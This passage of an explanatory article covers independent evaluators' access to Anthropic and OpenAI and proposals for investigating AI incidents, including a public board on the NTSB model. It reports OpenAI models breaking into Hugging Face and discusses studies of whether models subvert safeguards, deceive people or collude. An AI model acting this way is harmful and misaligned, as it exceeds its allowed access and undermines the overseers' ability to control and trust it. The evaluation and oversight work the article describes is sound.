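On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had begun to get this access. The six METR employees have company equipment, a place to work and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can make them remove sensitive information only in categories fixed in advance, but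 it decides which information belongs in those categories.

METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the removals, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. If METR reviewed an incident on these terms, the public would probably learn what METR concluded about the cause without seeing much of the evidence.

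Gyges considers METR unable to check Anthropic at all. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a building that hosts some of them. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. Staffing may be the easiest of these problems to solve, since METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Revocable access is more serious for incident reviews, because a company has the most reason to restrict access just after an embarrassing incident.

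OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on November 16.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert safeguards during training, testing and internal use | Six people for four months; OpenAI may remove confidential information |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second study of monitoring is planned | The first study covers only that run |
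| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

None of these is a general right to investigate incidents. Apollo's comes close, because one of its questions is whether models have attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff used them. However, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently (terms quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose that it declined. Apollo may also publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026).

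The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* would seriously hinder an incident review. Transluce can examine at least one internal-only model but cannot publish its results on it. This restriction matters because one of the models that broke into Hugging Face in July was an unreleased prototype. However, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives an unredacted report and can also hear complaints about access. Transluce doesn't regard its access as "employee-like", and treats incident investigations as separate work.

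Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that by December 4, Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed its pilot. The limits might prevent Apollo from determining whether OpenAI's models could act against users or whether the safeguards would catch them.

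### Proposals for independent investigations

METR published the most detailed proposal on July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. METR wants companies to log incidents in which agents act against people's intentions and to investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. As The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports, these researchers would establish which models took part, which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. The researchers would also try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the planned repair addresses the cause.

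For a full investigation, investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR expects this to take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower investigation first to establish basic facts.

OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigate the intrusion, but on much tighter terms. It initially planned for the investigators to spend two days on its premises, and later invited them back twice. They studied a single week of activity, and the agreed questions did not include how the behaviour had arisen. They couldn't run the model that had done most of the hacking, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. Securing a dangerous model this way is sensible, but it prevents investigators from testing whether the model would do the same again.

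Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside evaluators should be in place at a company before anything goes wrong, and that testing the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face intrusion because the problem arose much earlier in development. Embedded evaluators would already know the company's systems when an incident began, and could save logs that a later investigator might never see. But they might have to review safeguards they had approved themselves.

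A public investigation body would avoid that conflict and wouldn't need an invitation to investigate. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, is an obvious model. It doesn't regulate airlines, so it can criticise the regulator too, and US law keeps its accident reports out of lawsuits for damages. This separation answers part of the objection to reviews without blame, because the board explains the accident and the courts decide who pays damages. An AI board would need legal powers, secure facilities and people who understand frontier models, many of whom work for the companies it would investigate.

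The best arrangement may be for embedded evaluators to preserve the evidence and publish basic facts within days, and for a public body to take over the most serious cases, with the power to demand the model, the training records and interviews. Anthropic aims to propose by December 15, 2026, how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. For incidents, the proposal would need to settle who can open an investigation when the company objects.
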